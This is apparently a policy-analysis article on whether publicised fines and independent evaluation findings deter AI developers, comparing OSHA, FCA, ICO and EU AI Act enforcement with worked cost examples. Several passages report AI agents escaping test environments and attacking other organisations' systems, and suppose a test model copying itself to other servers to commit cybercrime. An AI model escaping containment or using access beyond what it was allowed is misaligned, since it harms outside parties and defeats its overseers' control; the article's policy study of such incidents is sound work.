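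The Commission didn't identify the recipients of the safety requests, but it did make the subjects public. They included protecting models from theft, the access developers give to outside evaluators, and what developers do with those evaluators' recommendations. Other developers could use these subjects as a list of things to check. A developer that didn't receive a request may still be under scrutiny. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

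It is also uncertain how much other firms will learn about later decisions. The Mondaq briefing predicts that the authorities will publicise measures against specific developers "in some cases". The Act's article on fines for developers of general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, provides for the Commission to inform a board of national representatives about these fines but doesn't mention publishing them. A large fine would be hard to keep quiet, but if a developer is ordered to correct a weak safeguard, competitors with the same weakness might never hear about it.

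The Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be its first. Both companies disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that proceedings could start that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

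Other developers may already have learned something about the law from these requests. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who generally agrees but says the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A developer that had assumed its internal tests were exempt now has a reason to secure them better. But the incidents had already given it a reason to do that, so it would be hard to credit the Commission with any improvement.

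### When the regulator can contact everyone

In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large AI developers had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data, such as clearer information and better assessments of their safeguards. The ten are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. X and xAI aren't on the list, and the ICO is investigating them instead, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*.

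These changes followed direct supervision, so they aren't evidence of spillover, and some are still only promises. But they suggest that general deterrence may matter less among the largest AI developers. OSHA relies on neighbouring workplaces to learn from each other's penalties, whereas the ICO could write to ten companies directly. Spillover matters more for the many smaller firms that build products on these developers' models or train their own. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) tells such firms that the standards in the ICO's report are relevant to them too, but nobody has measured whether they are paying attention.

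American state laws give other developers less to learn from. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. From 2027, the public will get an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits the developers' names. A penalty would be more visible, because the state's attorney general must go to court to obtain one. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois do not take effect until January 2027, so there are no cases under either yet.

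### Should regulators name firms before proving a breach?

Waiting for proof can take years. Three years passed between the ban on ChatGPT and the Rome ruling, and Britain's case against Clearview has lasted more than four. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. If a regulator announces an investigation at the start, customers can protect themselves, witnesses can come forward, and competitors can learn which practices concern the regulator while they are still engaged in them.

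In 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed naming firms under investigation whenever this served the public interest. It had previously named them only in exceptional circumstances. Mishcon de Reya's *Sixteen Years Of Enforcement Watch* (2026) describes the backlash from the House of Lords, other politicians and financial trade bodies. The FCA dropped the proposal in March 2025 and kept its exceptional-circumstances test.

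Critics had asked the FCA to publish regular anonymous accounts of its investigations instead, and it now does so in a bulletin also called *Enforcement Watch*. *Not (Necessarily) Naming And Shaming* (Saunders, 2026) summarises the first issue, which covers the 23 operations the FCA opened between June and December 2025.

| Under investigation | Operations | Named by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
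| Individuals only | 6 | None |
| Listed companies | 3 | All 3, after they announced it themselves |
| Unauthorised businesses | 2 | None |
| Authorised firms | 12 | 1 |

The FCA therefore named only one firm on its own initiative: The Claims Protection Agency, which handled compensation claims over car finance. It also confirmed that it was investigating two insurers, in the home and travel markets, without naming them.

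The Claims Protection Agency went to court to stop the announcement and lost. The court published its full ruling, with the company's name, in January 2026. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the FCA's own staff had first recommended an anonymous announcement. The director in charge pointed out that customers might want to withdraw before they owed the company a fee, and could do so only if they knew it was under investigation. The court accepted that reasoning. It also held that the circumstances must be exceptional compared with other investigations. A serious case isn't enough, because the FCA investigates only serious cases.

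This argument for naming firms is about customers and doesn't easily extend to deterrence. Customers need to know whether the FCA is investigating their own claims company, but a rival company mainly needs to know which sales tactics attracted the FCA's attention, and an anonymous account can explain that. The FCA's test allows announcements to prevent widespread malpractice, but according to the analysis on Mondaq, a wish to send a signal to the market probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

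The main objection to early naming is that it punishes firms that may have done nothing wrong. Sapper makes a similar complaint in *OSHA Shaming and the Rule of Law*, arguing that OSHA's press releases presented allegations as established facts and described proposed penalties as fines. In one release the agency accused an employer of "blatant disregard" of the rules, and a court dismissed all the charges years later.

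Sapper's complaint also affects how to read the evidence on deterrence, because the OSHA releases that apparently improved neighbouring workplaces announced penalties that employers could still contest. The best evidence that publicity deters therefore comes from publicity before the case was over. Naming a firm at the start of an investigation might not work as well, because OSHA had already inspected the workplace and decided that there were violations before issuing the releases.

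Naming innocent firms can also weaken deterrence, because a firm gains less from complying if it might be named anyway. In the running example, firms comply if doing so costs them less than $2 million. Suppose a firm that complies still has a 1% chance of being named in an investigation and losing $30 million in business. This adds an average of $0.3 million to the cost of complying, so only firms that can comply for less than $1.7 million will do so.

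A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing only after it has reached a decision and stating clearly that the firm may appeal. British courts already support this in finance. Mishcon de Reya describes a strong presumption in favour of publishing the FCA's decision notices, even when the firm is appealing. But a tribunal criticised an FCA press release issued at that stage, so the wording matters as well as the timing.

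Nobody seems to have tested whether anonymous accounts of enforcement deter other firms. Such accounts could raise managers' estimate of the chance of getting caught, and they can explain what a rule requires. The cookie study is some indirect evidence that explanation helps, since compliance followed guidance more closely than enforcement. Names may also matter less to competitors than regulators assume. In the American survey of polluting industries, news of penalties had prompted most firms to act, even though many managers didn't recognise a major case.

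However, a firm can't lose customers over an anonymous account, and a newspaper has less reason to print one. OSHA's releases worked best where local papers were likely to cover them, which suggests that an anonymous version would have had less effect. Anonymity may also fail when there are only a few firms. If a regulator says it is investigating "a leading AI developer", people will guess which one, and a developer that isn't under investigation may lose business.

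## When do sanctions and evaluation findings work differently?

A regulator can punish a firm only for breaking a rule, so a published sanction mainly concerns firms that are breaking the same rule or could easily do so. A developer whose safeguards go well beyond what the law requires has little to fear from a competitor's fine. An evaluation finding can affect even that developer, but only if someone whose decisions affect the developer reads the finding and acts on it.

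Firms that already comply with the law sometimes respond to sanctions. American plants cut their water pollution after a fine in their state, although the average plant was already well within its permit. Discharges vary from month to month, so a cautious manager keeps a margin below the limit. AI developers may also keep a margin where they can't tell exactly what a law requires. Evaluation findings, by contrast, may stop affecting a firm once it reaches the middle of a ranking, if only last place is embarrassing.

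### An example with one developer

Suppose a developer that has never been named in a sanction or an evaluation could add a safety measure for $1.5 million. No law requires the measure where the developer operates. A foreign regulator then fines a rival for not having it. The developer's expected penalty is still zero because it isn't breaking any rule, so it doesn't add the measure.

Now suppose an evaluator starts a testing programme. It has a 50% chance (q) of testing the developer and publishing the result, and a bad comparison would cost the developer $4 million (L) in lost business. The expected loss is 0.5 × $4 million, or $2 million, so the measure is worth its price.

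If the developer can refuse publication and only 30% of readers treat silence as a bad result, refusing costs 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million. The chance that the evaluator tests the developer at all is still only 50%, so the expected cost is $0.6 million. Skipping the measure and blocking a bad result is then cheaper than taking the measure.

| Situation | Expected cost of doing nothing | Does the developer pay $1.5 million for the measure? |
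|---|---|---|
| No legal duty, and a regulator fines a rival | $0 | No |
| Testing programme that publishes every result | $2.0 million | Yes |
| Testing programme with a right to refuse, 30% distrust silence | $0.6 million | No |

The right to refuse would make no difference to the decision if more than 75% of readers distrusted silence. But some readers account for more of the possible loss than others. If two business customers accounted for 80% of it and both distrusted silence, the expected cost would be $1.6 million, and the developer would adopt the measure even if nobody else noticed.

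The rival's fine could also affect the developer if it led customers to ask whether the developer had the same measure. But the developer would then be responding to its customers, much as it would after a bad evaluation.

### Who makes a firm pay for bad publicity?

Share prices give some idea of which kinds of misconduct lead customers and investors to act. When a company's market value falls by more than the cost of a penalty, investors presumably expect it to lose business or face worse terms.

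Reputational loss is hard to measure in the US, where news of an investigation often comes out in stages over several years. British financial regulators used to announce a case only when it was finished and they had set the penalty, and shareholders hardly ever sued afterwards. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used these conditions to study announcements between 2001 and January 2011. They started with 341 cases and kept 40 that involved listed companies, had not leaked and did not coincide with other news. They measured how far each company's shares moved over three days, compared with the market, then subtracted the fine and any compensation and treated the remainder as the reputational loss.

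The study's often-quoted finding that reputational losses were about nine times the fine is an average across all 40 cases. Results differed greatly between two kinds of misconduct. The percentages in the table are shares of the company's market value.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% | 0.15% |
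| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Reputational gain or loss | −2.31% | +0.43% | −1.41% |

When a company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products, the reputational loss was about 18 times the fine. A company worth £1 billion would have paid about £3 million in fines and compensation and lost another £23 million in value. When the harm fell on outsiders, for example because a bank had weak checks against money laundering, there was no sign of a reputational loss.

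With only 14 such cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.8% to a gain of about 2.7%, so a moderate loss is still possible. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but it shrinks by almost half when Armour and colleagues control for penalty size, company size, industry and whether the case came after the financial crisis began. They found no sign that bigger fines led to bigger reputational losses.

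Pollution mostly harms outsiders, and the results for it are similar. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' shares fell on news of a violation, but that the losses were related to the legal penalties and similar in size. According to a summary of the same name by Mirova, an asset manager, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of a company's value in the cases with penalty data, while its shares lost only 0.62%. The legal costs therefore more than account for the fall, and investors may already have expected some of those costs.

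Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result with the original data and found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases either. They also found that legal penalties had risen on average but had fallen relative to companies' market value. If fines are the main deterrent to polluters, this relative fall is a reason to expect less deterrence.

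*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier working paper, explains why customers might not react. In its example, an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. This harms people who fish downstream, but they don't buy electroplating, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The company's customers could, but they are still getting the same product.

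OSHA's press releases fit this account, because the people at risk were the employers' own workers, who could demand safer conditions or leave. Newsweek's 2009 environmental ranking fits it less well, because shares in the greenest companies did better than the rest. Investors may have taken a high rank as a sign of good management, or used the ranking to judge which companies future laws would hurt. All these studies measure losses at named firms, but other firms can learn from those losses how much they could lose themselves.

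*Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a VoxEU article by the researchers behind the British study, concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties when outsiders suffer. In the running example, with a 5% chance of punishment and no damage from publicity, the fine would have to rise from $10 million to more than $30 million before a firm would spend $1.5 million on complying.

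### Customers and outsiders in AI

If AI follows the same pattern, publicity should have more effect on failures that hurt customers than on risks to other people. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that market forces do much more to prevent AI from harming customers than from harming outsiders. A customer may follow a model's bad advice, or use a coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down the customer's systems. Outsiders would suffer if a model still in testing copied itself to other servers and committed serious cybercrimes.

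A bank that reads about a coding agent damaging a competitor's systems has an obvious reason to question its own supplier, but much less reason to ask whether the supplier's model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. For risks like biological weapons, L could be close to zero, or negative where customers prefer weaker filters.

Companies' reports to investors suggest that they see the risks this way. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the listed companies involved had described in filings to the US securities regulator. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to independent media.

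The difference also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures, but in none of its incidents of harm to society. Since 2016, companies have become much more open about system failures but hardly more open about harm to society. Discrimination and privacy fall in between, perhaps because the people affected can complain or sue.

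These filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors, so leaving out a harm to society suggests that a company doesn't expect the harm to cost it much, though it doesn't mean that the company ignores it. The comparison excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers only companies that were filing reports with the regulator. It also contains some evidence about spillover. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies began to mention new types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, rather than following those that had mentioned them first.

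Customers may still treat harm to an outsider as a warning about the product. A business that gives an AI agent access to its computers has reason to worry when it reads that the agent broke into someone else's, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Karpoff and colleagues cite a similar argument about pollution, that customers may start to doubt a company's products when they learn it has discharged waste or falsified documents. Publicity about escaped agents might therefore affect other developers more than publicity about weapons would, even though both risks fall mainly on outsiders.

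Insurers could make developers pay for some of the harm to outsiders. An insurer that has to compensate the victims of an accident has a reason to read evaluations and to charge careless developers more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some insurers now exclude AI-related harms altogether, and argues that independent audits would help insurers and business customers understand the risks better. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less.

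However, insurance is least likely to develop for the worst risks. A developer that couldn't afford to compensate the victims of a catastrophe has little reason to insure against that liability. Trout therefore expects insurers to strongly influence these risks only if the law requires developers to buy cover.

### Conditions that favour one or the other

| Condition | Published sanction | Evaluation finding |
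|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the duty | Other firms must be able to tell whether they are breaking the same rule | No duty needed, but firms must know what would earn a better result |
| Chance of being next | Managers must believe that the regulator could catch and punish them | The evaluator must test most firms, or regularly add new ones |
| Comparability of firms | Other firms must be doing something similar to what the regulator punished | Readers must be able to compare results |
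| Validity of the test | The evidence must survive an appeal | Firms must not be able to raise their scores without improving |
| Number of firms | Can influence thousands of firms if the news reaches them | Easiest when there are few enough to test them all |
| Jurisdiction | Frightens only firms that the regulator can punish | Can cover foreign firms if the evaluator can get hold of their products |
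| Power of staff, buyers and insurers | Helpful, but a large enough fine can work without it | Essential, unless managers care about the result themselves |

An unclear legal duty weakens the deterrent effect of a sanction more than that of a finding. There is a dispute over whether the EU AI Act covers models still in testing, so a developer that reads about a penalty for an escaped test model may expect the penalty to be overturned on appeal. An evaluator can report that a model escaped without resolving whether the Act applies.

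Evaluators have more difficulty comparing firms. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers in 2025 and found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any evaluation of how well their safeguards work. Developers published more about what their models can do, which helps sell the models. A customer looking for the best safeguards therefore has very few results to compare.

A fine can shift business to foreign rivals that do more harm. A bad test result can also lead customers to switch to a more harmful developer if nobody has tested that developer. This risk is smaller when an evaluator covers the whole market, because customers can then see which alternatives are better.

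### A few developers or thousands of workplaces

News of a penalty should most affect managers who know little about the regulator, like those in the running example who raised their estimate of the chance of punishment from 2% to 5%. It should have less effect on managers at a leading AI developer, which regulators already watch closely. Suppose these managers already put their chance of punishment for a serious breach at 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Under the same rule for updating beliefs, a rival's penalty would raise their estimate only to 52%. They might still learn from the case what the regulator objects to.

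The first few cases under a new law could have a larger effect. Developers can't yet know, for example, how strictly the European Commission will enforce the AI Act. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the estimate would rise from 50% to 68%. Closely watched companies also don't necessarily expect punishment, especially if they have seen courts annul large fines.

Evaluation findings should suit a small industry better. An evaluator can test every leading developer and repeat the tests each year, which makes q high. A missing evaluation is also easier to notice than it would be among thousands of workplaces. If four of the five best-known developers publish an evaluation, customers may ask why the fifth hasn't, as long as they know that evaluators approached all five. Trout also reviews economic models in which concern for reputation does less to make products safe as the number of competitors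 grows.

But when there are only a few firms, each has more bargaining power over an evaluator that needs its consent, because losing one company out of five would leave a large gap in the results. OSHA, by contrast, doesn't need to offer workplaces favourable terms to inspect them.

The many smaller companies that build products on the leading developers' models are more like the workplaces OSHA regulates. If an evaluator could test only 1% of them, a company that stood to lose $4 million from a bad result would have an expected loss of $40,000. Penalties for breaking a clear rule might influence more of these companies, but only if the companies hear about the penalties. OSHA could rely on local newspapers to spread the news, but an AI regulator would probably need trade publications or the developers that supply the models.

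### Findings that lead to investigations

Bodies that test AI models, such as government safety institutes, generally can't fine anyone, but a regulator can use their findings to decide whom to investigate. This could make a finding more alarming to other developers with the same weakness, because they would fear a penalty as well as a bad result.

In a similar case, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies disclosed their own findings about their escaped agents, and it may soon open formal investigations. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office sent the questions on the advice of a panel of scientific experts. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, which suggests that the Commission was looking beyond the two companies.

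The companies facing investigation are the ones that published what had happened, so other developers with similar incidents might keep quiet. If only published findings can lead to a fine, a developer with the right to block publication has even more reason to do so.

One solution is for evaluators to send their results to the regulator whether or not the public sees them. In the example, suppose the law now requires the $1.5 million measure, and a bad result carries a 20% chance of a $10 million fine. If the developer blocks publication, it still loses $1.2 million from readers who distrust silence, plus an expected $2 million from the fine. With a 50% chance of being tested, the total is

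0.5 × ($1.2 million + $2 million) = $1.6 million.

The developer therefore adopts the measure, even without counting any publicity from the fine. The expected cost would be $1 million from the fine and $0.6 million from readers' suspicion, so neither alone would have been enough. The combination only works if the developer can't avoid the test. A law requiring audits would prevent this, while members might leave a voluntary programme.

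A legal duty can also change how people judge a bad finding. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that damage to a firm's reputation depends partly on the law, because people judge a wrongdoer by the penalty it could expect as well as by what it did. For example, a developer may look careless if it skips an optional test, but much worse if it skips a compulsory one despite a heavy fine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a related case for verifying the safety measures that companies disclose, because companies that depart from best practice would then stand out and attract more scrutiny.

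### Penalties for false results

Regulators can also punish developers for misreporting test results. Like any sanction, this requires a breach, but a duty to report accurately is simpler than a duty to be safe. A regulator can show that a developer changed its figures or left out a failed test without deciding how much risk is acceptable. This duty can also affect developers at any level of safety, since a careful company can exaggerate its results as easily as a careless one.

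There are precedents in pollution control, which also relies on companies' own figures. According to Karpoff and colleagues, prosecutors charged the chemicals company FMC Corporation in 1980 with giving the Environmental Protection Agency false data about how much carbon tetrachloride it had released into a West Virginia river.

Penalties for false reports might also damage a firm's reputation, which usually doesn't happen when the harm falls on outsiders. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that companies that had published false accounts lost over 7.5 times as much from reputational damage as from legal penalties. A developer that lies about whether its model could help build a weapon endangers outsiders, but it also deceives customers and investors who may have relied on the result.

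The reputational loss probably depends on whom the company misled. The 14 British cases in which outsiders suffered showed no reputational loss as a group, and seven of them were failures to report transactions properly to the regulator. Customers and investors may not care much about a false or missing report that they never expected to read. False accounts also affect investors' money more directly than a false safety result does, so a false safety result might cost a company less than 7.5 times the fine, even if it was public.

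A penalty for false statements can also lead companies to say less. American companies can be liable for misleading investors in their securities filings, but they have a lot of freedom in describing risks. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the AI incidents in the study. When a filing had already mentioned the type of risk, the company usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms. AI developers could likewise respond to penalties for false test results by publishing vaguer results or none. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to specify which tests developers must run and which figures they must publish, including the results of tests that their models failed.
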